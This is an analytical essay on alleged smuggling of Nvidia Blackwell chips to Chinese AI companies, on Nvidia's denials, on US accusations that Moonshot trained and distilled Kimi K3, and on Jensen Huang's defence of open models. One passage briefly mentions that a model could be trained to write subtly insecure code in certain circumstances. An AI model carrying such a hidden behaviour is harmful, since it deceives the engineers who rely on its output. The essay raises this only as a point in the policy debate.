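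An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that the company hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners. The spokesperson added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

*Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips* (Suresh, 2025) gives Nvidia's full statement, but its headline overstates it. The spokesperson cast doubt on only one route by which the chips might have reached DeepSeek, so the statement could still have been true if DeepSeek had got its Blackwells another way.

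The next allegation came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) described the training as a possible violation of US export controls.

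The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and say it had used Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*. This made the accusation very hard to test from outside, because a model with no trace of Nvidia hardware would fit both the official's account and an honest claim by DeepSeek to have used Huawei chips.

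Nvidia had called The Information's report far-fetched, but it declined to comment on the government's allegation. The Chinese embassy complained about American export controls in general and did not address the substance of the allegation, according to a Reuters account carried by Arab News. This is the earlier allegation most like the one Kratsios made about Moonshot five months later. In both cases, a US official said that a Chinese company had trained a model on Blackwells and accused it of distilling American models.

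### Supermicro and the Thai companies

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board.

The prosecutors alleged that the three had arranged for a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and Commerce Department inspectors. No court has yet tested these accusations, and the law presumes all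 three innocent.

Anthropic published its post on 30 April 2025, Nvidia dismissed the "tall tales" within two days, and Huang said on 17 May that there was no evidence of diversion. If the prosecutors are right, roughly $170 million worth of servers was moving to China each week throughout that period. That would also make the Financial Times's figure of $1 billion in three months less surprising, because this one scheme would have accounted for half as much in about three weeks.

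Huang responded in May 2026, after Taiwanese prosecutors had detained three people in a similar case. "Ultimately, Super Micro has to run its own company," he told reporters, adding that he hoped it would improve its compliance and "avoid that from happening in the future". The quotes are from *Nvidia CEO Urges Super Micro To “Enhance Compliance” Amid AI Chip-Smuggling Probe*, a repost of a Bloomberg report. A year earlier, Huang had said he had seen no evidence of smuggling. By hoping to avoid it "in the future", he seemed to accept that it had already happened, though he placed the responsibility on his customer.

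The Justice Department did not name the South-East Asian company. On 8 May Bloomberg reported that US officials suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips through Thailand to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The Thai company involved was OBON, according to the Senate letter. The public evidence against OBON consisted of reports of US officials' suspicions.

The next day, a second Thai company, SiamAI, responded to accusations that it had evaded the controls on Supermicro's and Nvidia's products. It said it "has not engaged in the export of AI servers to China" and was fully committed to US export and re-export laws. *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (Setboonsarng, 2026) reported this denial alongside the figures from the New York case.

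SiamAI's denial was more direct than anything Nvidia had said, because it addressed SiamAI's own conduct. But it covered only exports by SiamAI, so it did not rule out that a customer or another company had moved servers SiamAI once handled.

Setboonsarng's account also gave the impression that all $2.5 billion of the servers went to China. According to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, the South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of 2025. The total that reached China may be much higher, since an FBI official quoted in the same release described a conspiracy to sell billions of dollars' worth to Chinese buyers, but prosecutors did not give a total.

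In another American case, prosecutors alleged that three people began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers from a Californian company and ship them to China, also through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*. Fortune described the case in May 2026 as one in a growing list.

### Warren's questions and Nvidia's answers in June

On 1 June 2026 Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, the director who chaired the board's audit committee. She quoted Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion and set it against the criminal cases. Her four questions were about what the board had done:

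- whether the audit committee agreed that the diversion of Nvidia's products was a material risk to the company
- whether it had evaluated export compliance, checks on customers and monitoring after a sale since the Supermicro indictment
- whether it had commissioned any independent evaluation
- what records it had received to support the executives' public claims that there was "no evidence"

The last question was the hardest for Nvidia because Warren was asking whether anyone had looked for evidence of smuggling. A company can honestly say it has no such evidence if it has never looked for any.

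Some of Warren's other evidence was weaker. She cited a claim by Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products. That would be tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than prosecutors had alleged. The figure combined smuggling with business through South-East Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been legal. Warren also contrasted the smuggling cases with Huang's remark that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero, but the two are compatible if he meant legal sales.

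She asked for answers by 18 June. In the meantime, a letter dated 4 June, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, invited Huang to a public hearing a week later on export controls and Nvidia's business in China.

In mid-May, Anthropic published a paper arguing that Chinese AI companies stayed close to the American ones partly by smuggling chips and partly by renting them abroad. Nvidia next answered smuggling allegations publicly in June, when its head for Latin America, Marcio Aguiar, denied at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that the region had been a route for restricted chips.

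Aguiar said that when businesses in countries where Nvidia had never sold anything requested large quantities of chips, the company asked what the chips were for and where the data centre was. If the answers weren't good enough, "we do not sell", according to Patrick, in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*.

At Nvidia's annual shareholder meeting on 24 June, a shareholder asked Huang whether the company was concerned that its products were reaching restricted users. Huang answered that national security came before commercial opportunities and that Nvidia complied with US export controls. He said Nvidia sold its data centre chips to large, well-known customers and that its compliance work had "repeatedly stopped would-be smugglers", according to the transcript in NetEase's *英伟达2026股东大会* (2026).

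He then said, in remarks that made headlines, that piecing together an advanced data centre from smuggled products was "a dead end" and would be "extremely difficult", because these data centres are large integrated systems that need networking, software and continuing support. He added that Nvidia would not support or repair restricted products.

Shareholders had also asked which board committee was responsible for diversion risk. In its *2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Questions & Answers* (2026), Nvidia named its nominating and corporate governance committee, together with the whole board. Warren had addressed her questions to a different committee, the audit committee. Nvidia said that the board and the governance committee reviewed the subject regularly, but it gave no findings.

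### What "no evidence" means

The table sorts the replies by the argument Nvidia or Huang made.

| Date | Occasion | No evidence has reached us | Smuggling is impractical | We obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's post | – | Equipment is large and heavy | – |
| May 2025 | Huang in Taipei | "No evidence" of any diversion | System weighs nearly two tons | Customers know the rules |
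| July 2025 | Financial Times report | – | Inefficient without support | – |
| December 2025 | The Information on DeepSeek | No substantiation or tips | "Far-fetched" | Nvidia pursues any tip |
| February 2026 | US official on DeepSeek | No comment | No comment | No comment |
| May 2026 | Supermicro case | – | – | Supermicro should improve its compliance |
| June 2026 | Aguiar in Rio | – | – | Nvidia refuses suspicious orders |
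| June 2026 | Shareholder meeting | – | "Dead end" | Nvidia complies with export controls |

Nvidia did not claim in any of the 2026 replies that there was no evidence of smuggling. That claim would have been difficult to make after the Supermicro indictment.

Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of chip diversion. That claim covers what the FBI, customs officers and journalists know as well as what Nvidia knows, and he had no way of checking it, because investigators don't normally tell a supplier what they have found. In December 2025, Nvidia's spokesperson made the narrower claim that the company had seen no evidence. Neither statement amounts to a claim that no diversion was happening.

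The fact that Nvidia had seen no sign of smuggling is strong evidence against it only if Nvidia was likely to notice. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that a large smuggling scheme is as likely to exist as not. If such a scheme had a one-in-five chance of producing a tip that reached Nvidia, the outsider should still put the chance that it exists at 44% after hearing that there was no tip. If Nvidia would have noticed nine schemes out of ten, that chance would fall to 9%.

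These numbers are only an illustration, but the real chance of noticing was probably low in 2025, because Nvidia relied on its partners to monitor where its products went. The alleged conspirators in the Supermicro case included a co-founder of Supermicro, one of those partners, and they allegedly deceived its compliance staff and government inspectors. Huang gave assurances that customers monitor themselves, but that offers little protection if a senior person at the customer is involved.

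None of this shows that Huang was lying in May 2025. Prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro charges ten months after he spoke, and he may have known nothing about the servers. But Anthropic had already referred publicly to documented cases, so he could have asked what they were. If he repeated the claim in November, it was much harder to defend, because the Financial Times had by then described contracts and filings, and the Justice Department was announcing arrests. Criminal charges don't prove guilt, but the material behind them is evidence. The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Huang acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

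### Is smuggling impractical?

Huang's point about weight is true of a GB300 rack, but it doesn't apply to the much lighter eight-chip servers or to a single chip. Chang raised this objection about the B200 servers in the DeepSeek report, and Serrano (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*, raised it about Huang's statement in Taipei. Even for the large racks, weight is less of an obstacle than Huang suggested, because freight companies move heavier machines across borders every day.

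Nvidia's argument about support is stronger. A buyer who can't get replacement parts will lose chips over time, and a big training cluster is hard to keep running even with the manufacturer's help. But lack of support makes training more difficult, not impossible, and the added difficulty can be estimated.

The earlier rough figure for training a model like K3 was 1,600 Blackwell chips, or 200 eight-chip servers, running for 70 days. If one chip in ten fails each year, about 30 would fail during the training run. If each failure permanently disabled a whole server, the buyer would need about 30 spare servers, or 15% more. That is expensive, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that can't buy the chips legally. The calculation also assumes that nobody other than Nvidia can repair the servers.

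Smuggled chips can keep running the software they already have even if Nvidia refuses to repair them. Nvidia could disable them only through some remote mechanism, and it opposed proposals to require one.

Support matters more for 72-chip racks than for ordinary servers, because the chips share one cooling system and a dense set of connections, so a fault can affect many of them at once. Huang's argument is therefore strongest for GB300 racks smuggled into China, which is relevant to Kratsios's accusation because he named the GB300. The argument does not apply to a rack that stays in Thailand with an owner who is entitled to Nvidia's support and rents it to someone else.

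Nvidia called smuggled data centres inefficient, which most naturally meant less efficient than data centres it had supplied and would maintain. Chinese AI companies didn't have that option. Their alternatives to smuggled Blackwells were renting chips abroad, using the Nvidia chips they could get legally, or using Chinese ones. According to Chang, DeepSeek had struggled to train a model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short of domestic chips Chinese companies were. If they were that short, some would accept higher prices and more breakdowns.

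The black market is the best evidence against Huang's claim in Taipei that smuggled chips are useless without Nvidia's help. If he were right, buyers should have learned this quickly and stopped paying for them, but the Financial Times found a thriving trade. Huang could answer that the chips went to small users and that nobody had built a large training cluster from them. That may be true, and neither the newspaper reports nor the indictments settle it, but it is a much narrower claim than the one he made.

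### Does obeying the law prevent diversion?

Nvidia may well have complied with every export rule. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors charged individuals and accused neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. But chips are usually diverted after Nvidia has sold them, and the people who divert them may be customers of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's compliance would therefore help establish who is to blame, but not where the chips are.

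BIS also expects exporters to investigate "red flags", unusual circumstances suggesting that a product is going somewhere it shouldn't. A company that proceeds without resolving them risks being treated as if it had known where the product was going, and deliberately avoiding that information can make the penalty worse. So Nvidia could not rely on having no evidence of smuggling if it had ignored warning signs. Warren asked about records and audits for this reason, though her letter did not establish that Nvidia had ignored any.

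Aguiar's account and Huang's remark about would-be smugglers show that people tried to get chips for smuggling and that Nvidia turned some of them away. Neither man said how many bad orders Nvidia refused or how many got through, so we can't judge how well the checks worked. The checks Aguiar described would catch an unknown company in an unlikely country. They would be less likely to catch a bad order from an established server maker, but in June Huang cited Nvidia's sales to well-known companies as a reassurance.

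In July 2026, at the urging of the White House, Nvidia went further by drawing up a list of approved buyers and sending staff to check customers' data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. These checks suggest that the company could have found out more about its customers than it had before.

On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's post, Taiwanese authorities searched the home and workplace of an Nvidia employee they suspected of falsifying business documents in connection with the Supermicro affair. They said they were not investigating Nvidia as a company. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that smuggling was a "nonstarter", that the company mainly sold to well-known partners who helped it comply with the rules, and that diverted products would get no service, support or updates.

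## What the White House and Jensen Huang said in July 2026

In the published accounts of his interview on Tuesday 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post, Huang disagreed with the Trump administration about whether American companies should be free to use Chinese open-weight models, but did not discuss which chips Moonshot had.

### From K3's release to the interview

Moonshot previewed K3 on Thursday 16 July. Coutures, Drew and Holmes report in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that the model took first place on an important programming leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. It was also much cheaper than its American rivals. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

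American companies were already using Moonshot's earlier models. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, had used Kimi to build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash used it for some simpler work. Any restriction on Chinese models would therefore affect American businesses as well as Moonshot.

Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell after the release, as they had in response to DeepSeek in January 2025. Investors feared that cheaper, more efficient models would weaken the case for heavy spending on data centres, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*.

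On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He meant signs that Chinese companies had trained their models on American models' output. He said the United States could impose sanctions on the companies responsible and suggested it might act within weeks. In the remarks that news outlets quoted, he talked about intellectual property and did not mention chips.

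Huang spoke to Mike Allen of Axios a few hours later in Fort Worth, Texas. He was there to open a new phase of a factory where the Taiwanese company Wistron builds AI systems for Nvidia. At the ceremony, executives signed the first GB300 module made at the plant, according to Hillwood (2026), the developer of the surrounding business park. Kratsios named the same product the next day, apparently by coincidence.

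Huang's remarks about K3 were published about eleven and a half hours before the accusation. Lee (2026), in *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'*, reported on them for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes at 10:50 a.m. on 22 July in Taipei, which was 10:50 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington. Kratsios posted on X at 10:16 a.m. on Wednesday in Washington, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number.

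### Kratsios's post

Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that this was "likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of distilling Fable. He was less certain about the purpose of the servers and access than about the fact that Moonshot had them. The alleged acts would also break different rules, if they broke any.

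| Claim | How firmly Kratsios put it | Would it break a rule if true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | As a fact | Yes. The supplier needed an export licence, which BIS would have been expected to refuse |
| Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | As a fact | Not necessarily. US rules in July generally allowed a Thai owner to rent out chips |
| Moonshot trained its models on them | "Likely" | Not in itself, if the models were commercial |
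| Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 | "We have information" | Probably Anthropic's terms of service, but not export controls |

The claim that Moonshot acquired servers is therefore the most serious for export controls. In the passages that news outlets quoted, Kratsios did not give the number of servers, the seller, the date or the location. The servers would need a licence wherever they were, but their location matters a great deal for establishing how they got there. If a GB300 rack is in Beijing, somebody must have moved it across a border unlawfully, unless BIS made a very surprising exception. If the rack belongs to a Moonshot subsidiary in Thailand, it might have come from a supplier who didn't know who the customer's parent company was.

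Reporters interpreted the part about Thailand differently. Chiacu, in the first Reuters account, wrote that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. Quartz wrote that the company had acquired them in Thailand, while CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* described servers "either newly acquired or through Thailand". Kratsios used two verbs and mentioned Thailand only with "accessed". The most natural reading is that Moonshot owned some GB300s and used others that belonged to someone else.

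The Next Web wrote that Moonshot's conduct had breached US export rules, but did not distinguish between buying the chips and renting access to them, a difference that matters legally. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that renting remained generally lawful until November, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres in Thailand and three of its neighbours.

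Kratsios was also more cautious about training than many accounts of his post suggest. He wrote "likely" and referred to "its AI models" without naming K3. Moonshot could have used the chips for K3, an earlier Kimi or experiments towards the next one. The claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips is a reasonable guess at what he meant, but it goes further than what he wrote. Later in July, The Information cited three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwells.

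Kratsios published no evidence with the post, which left outsiders in July with only his word. Governments often have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting an informant or an investigation, so the omission does not show that he was wrong. His accusation was more credible than the one against DeepSeek in February, which came from an anonymous official. Kratsios used his own name and specified a product and a country, and he would have looked foolish if Moonshot had shown that he made it up.

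Kratsios devoted more of the post to the distillation charge than to the chips. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale and to switch between methods of access to avoid detection. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. But those exchanges took place months before Fable came out, and Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the new ones. AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained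 "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", as quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Those dates are good evidence that Moonshot did not build the whole of K3 from Fable's output. But Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, and developers can add another model's answers near the end of training, in a stage much shorter than the rest. Some people had also been using Fable before July, since US officials disrupted foreign users' access to it around the middle of June, as Fortune (2026) recounted. Moonshot may therefore have had a month or more. The essay *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, on the forum LessWrong, concluded that distillation, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but came nowhere near explaining all of it.

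### The reactions in Washington and Beijing

Later on Wednesday, Bessent wrote on X that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He had threatened Chinese AI companies in general the day before.

The blacklist was the Entity List. BIS already presumed that it would refuse Moonshot a licence for Blackwells, so a listing would have changed little in the rules on those chips. It would have mattered more for the H20s and H200s that Moonshot might otherwise have received under licence in China. Sanctions could have kept American investors away while Moonshot was trying to raise money. Anyone could download the model from 27 July, and neither measure would have recalled copies that people already had.

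The administration was further from acting than Bessent's posts implied. An official told Schwartz that discussions about the Entity List were still preliminary, according to *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Bessent was also expected to lead the first official talks between the United States and China on AI in September, before a planned visit by Xi Jinping. The talks gave him a reason to delay any penalty, and perhaps also a reason to have one available as leverage.

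Other officials and companies focused on the alleged copying. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Sarah Heck, who works on public policy at Anthropic, wrote that Chinese theft of American models created serious risks to national security.

The Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond in time for Reuters's first report, but its spokesperson, Liu Chang, later called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". He said that China respected intellectual property and that Americans should stop "smearing and discrediting" its achievements in AI. By 24 July China was also insisting that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

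Liu's phrase "entirely unfounded" could cover the chips, but the rest of his reply was about intellectual property. He did not say that Moonshot had no GB300s, and the embassy may not have known. Moonshot would know, but it did not respond to Reuters, CyberScoop or The Next Web. Xian's joke was an employee's personal post and was only about distillation. Nobody at Moonshot publicly denied having the chips in the first days after the accusation.

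### Huang's case for open models

The interview lasted an hour, and Axios based at least two articles on it. Officials were not debating Huang directly, so his arguments have to be compared with what they said before and after the interview.

Allen asked Huang whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models, and Huang answered "absolutely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said.

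In public, Huang and the administration were closer on open models than the coverage suggested. Kratsios wrote in the same post that the United States strongly supported the development of open-weight models. Bessent said the administration also supported open source, but that "what we do not support is IP theft".

However, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had considered making American companies that used Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly guarantee the security of a model they hadn't built, so such conditions might have worked much like a ban.

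In an April cable to its embassies, the State Department also wrote that models made by unauthorised distillation could match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost without matching their full performance. The cable predated K3, but K3 ranked behind Fable in Moonshot's own tests, which is consistent with the cable's claim. Customers could still choose K3, the cheaper model, if it is good enough for their work.

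Huang called it a "misconception" that downloaded models give Beijing a back door. He said a company that downloads a model can change it and run it in a "sandbox", an environment where the company decides what the model can reach. He was right about the simplest form of spying, because a model can't send anything to China from a computer that has no connection there.

This argument depends on users running their own copies. When Huang spoke, Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so to try K3, a company generally had to send its data to Moonshot. Even after the weights were published on 27 July, few companies had the 64 or more linked chips that Moonshot recommended. Most would have used a hosting company, which might have been American and trustworthy but would still have handled their data.

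A sandbox is also less useful against a model that gives bad advice. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code in certain circumstances, and the damage would occur when an engineer copied that code into a product. Huang answered that outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and build defences. Researchers can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they can't work out how it will behave by reading its weights, as a programmer might by reading source code.

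Officials reportedly feared that China could use the models for surveillance, and they considered conditions that would have made American users prove that it could not. Huang thought relying on too few models was more dangerous. He argued that if everyone used one model, it would become a "single point of attack" and the world would be much more vulnerable.

Huang applied the same principle to American companies. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Huang said the company should offer Mythos to everyone and fix problems quickly as they appeared. He saw little benefit in holding Anthropic back because capable open models were already available.

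Huang said investors had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi", as they had misunderstood DeepSeek's. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said, because cheaper models would bring AI to more people and businesses, and all that use would need chips.

Whether he was right depends on how much use grows. At the prices above, a customer who moved from Fable to K3 would have to use more than three times as much AI to spend the same amount. But Nvidia's sales depend on how much computing customers need, and K3 is a very large model that needs a lot of it. If Moonshot charged less mainly because it made less profit on each answer, even a modest increase in use would require more chips. Nvidia's revenue kept growing strongly through the autumn, though this had many causes besides open models.

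None of the officials disputed Huang's prediction about chip sales. They worried that Chinese competition could hurt the companies that make American models even while Nvidia prospered. Huang replied that there was "zero possibility" of China driving them out of business. He argued that people would try AI through a free model and that many would then pay for the convenience and reliability of a closed one. He may be right about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were his customers, and he stood to sell chips whichever companies won.

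Huang said that distillation, "learning from AI, learning from other sources of knowledge", was fundamental to intelligence. He accepted that companies should face consequences if they broke contracts or violated privacy, but he didn't think such misconduct justified banning the models.

Like Huang, Kratsios thought some distillation was acceptable and some was not. He wrote that legitimate distillation played a "vital role" in open innovation, but objected to distillation that was large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing American technology. Huang considered unacceptable distillation chiefly a contractual matter for companies to settle, while Kratsios and Bessent considered it theft that the government should punish.

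Shen reported that several AI experts agreed with Huang on this. They argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic's terms of service could still forbid it. Some critics were unsympathetic to the American companies' complaint because those companies had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

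Under Huang's principle, the government could punish anyone who supplied Moonshot with GB300s and still let Americans use K3. His comments to Axios were consistent with Kratsios's claim about the chips, since a person can believe both that Moonshot broke the law to train K3 and that an American company should be allowed to run it.

Huang continued to defend open models after the accusation. On 24 July, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI* (Liang, 2026) described his stance against possible sanctions as increasingly forceful. Five days later, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models* (Hess, 2026) reported that he had again spoken in favour of open models. As far as these reports show, he was still talking about the use of the models, not the chips used to train them.

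Nvidia helped people run K3. Teams from Nvidia and Moonshot worked with the developers of SGLang, a program for running large models, so that it would support K3 on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia also published instructions for running K3 on several of its products, including the GB300. Anyone with the right chips could use this software, so it isn't evidence of which chips Moonshot used to train K3. But it does show that Nvidia was publicly supporting Moonshot's model five days after the White House accused the company.

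### How the two stories became one

Axios called Huang's comments a direct challenge to Trump officials, which was accurate, because those officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Its article did not mention Moonshot's chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the interview, which appeared in Fortune about six and a half hours after Kratsios's post, did not mention the chip claim either. Both articles correctly presented the argument as one about open models.

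The confusion began when reporters put the interview and the accusation into the same story. The Next Web opened with Kratsios's claims about the chips and distillation, then immediately added that Nvidia's chief executive said "the fix is to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it". Further down, under the heading "Nvidia's dissent", it wrote that Huang had taken "the other side", meaning the other side of the argument about Chinese models. But a reader who had just learned that Moonshot was accused of getting banned Nvidia chips could easily think that Nvidia was denying the accusation.

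The Next Web also summarised Huang as arguing that shutting China out would push it to build its own technology. He had often said this about chip exports, but Axios and Fortune did not report it from the interview. Including it made the interview seem to be about chips.

An article from the financial news service Benzinga, republished by Webull as *Bessent Wants Chinese AI Sanctioned, But Jensen Huang Says Distillation Is Learning*, gave the events in the right order but presented them as an exchange. After quoting Huang on Chinese models, it continued, "The White House disagrees", and said the accusation came within hours of his comments. Kratsios may have had Huang in mind, but the quoted parts of his post don't refer to Huang. Bessent had been making similar complaints before Huang spoke, which suggests that the administration was already preparing its case.

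Byoviral's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), a summary of several outlets' reports, reversed the order of events. It described the accusation about banned chips and then presented Huang as leading the industry's reaction to "these government actions", although he had spoken on Tuesday and they happened on Wednesday.

Meanwhile, news coverage was presenting the chip claim with more certainty. Less than two hours after the post, Saleem (2026) wrote in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash* that the company had used the chips to train K3, although the headline attributed this to an official. The article's web address referred to "solid evidence", but Kratsios had published none. The next day, ChinaTechNews.com ran The Next Web's story under a new headline, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which did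 not attribute the claim to anyone.

None of these outlets quoted Huang as denying that Moonshot had Blackwells. Readers assumed he had denied it, and they had some reason to. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and Nvidia had dismissed several later reports of smuggling.

### Did Nvidia ever answer the claim?

Huang does not appear to have commented publicly on Moonshot's chips between 22 July and the end of November. Nvidia did not respond when The Next Web asked about Kratsios's post, and its statement on smuggling two days later was about the Supermicro case in Taiwan.

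Nvidia came closest to answering on 10 November, after Bloomberg reported on documents describing a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, China. Nvidia said that the firms involved were not its customers and did not receive its support (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputed the documents.

Nvidia's statement was about its own relationship with those firms, so it could be true even if all 32 servers were running in Qingyang, because someone who buys from a smuggler is not Nvidia's customer. The statement did not address the GB300s that Kratsios had described in July. The documents dated the rental to August, after Moonshot had released K3.

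Huang also resigned as chief executive that month, two days after the Bloomberg report. Nvidia announced his return on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board said information from the US government had left it confident he posed no risk to national security.

Huang's silence about Moonshot is very weak evidence of whether Kratsios was right, because it has several plausible explanations. Huang may not have known whether the company had the chips, or his lawyers may have advised him not to discuss a matter under investigation. He also needed the administration's goodwill.

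## What later reporting showed about Moonshot's chips

Kratsios published no evidence for his accusation in July, so outsiders have had to judge it mostly from later news reports. These give good support to the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips, but much less to his claims that the company had acquired GB300s and used others in Thailand.

### How Moonshot reportedly trained K3

In the last week of July, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same article, reported that the Blackwells were in the data centres of two other Chinese companies. Those data centres were apparently in China, because Tom's Hardware said the chips had got past Chinese import controls as well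 as American export controls. Neither company had enough Blackwells to train K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers across data centres.

Splitting a training run between buildings is awkward. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text, and the sites then exchange their updates to the parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, a full exchange would be 5.6 terabytes. A 400-gigabit line between the buildings would take almost two minutes to carry that. Engineers can compress the updates, exchange them less often or put different parts of the model in different places, but a company with enough chips in one building would have little reason to split the run.

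The Information's sources described ordinary eight-chip servers belonging to other Chinese companies. If they had only been repeating the White House, they would probably have talked about GB300s in Thailand. This difference makes their account more credible because it looks like separate evidence, although the government may have spoken to some of the same people.

The sources were anonymous, and the accounts of what they said don't include the number of chips or how the two companies got them. "Including" Blackwells could mean that Blackwells did nearly all the computing or a small part of it. According to the headline in Tom's Hardware, Moonshot itself circumvented both countries' controls, but if the sources were right, the chips were already in the two companies' data centres when Moonshot used them. Moonshot could still have broken US export regulations, which also forbid anyone to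 use a controlled product knowing that it was exported unlawfully.

A researcher at a large Chinese technology company gave The Information a reason Moonshot would go to such trouble. The researcher said that Chinese AI chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's, that buyers had to wait several months for them, and that training a leading model on them was difficult or impossible.

One small technical clue is that K3's model card lists the weights in MXFP4, a compact 4-bit format that Blackwells can process directly and Nvidia's earlier chips can't. But developers can imitate the format on older chips during training, and some of AMD's chips support it too. The format is better evidence of the hardware Moonshot AI expected K3's users to have than of the hardware it used to train the model.

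Two people told The Information that Moonshot was also discussing a successor, Kimi K4, which would be larger than K3 and need additional advanced Nvidia chips. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, described K4 as significantly larger. The reports that followed in November were mostly about where Moonshot was looking for those chips.

### The servers in Qingyang

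The most detailed evidence comes from the documents that Bloomberg reported on 10 November, which describe Moonshot renting 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot has disputed this evidence more directly than any other.

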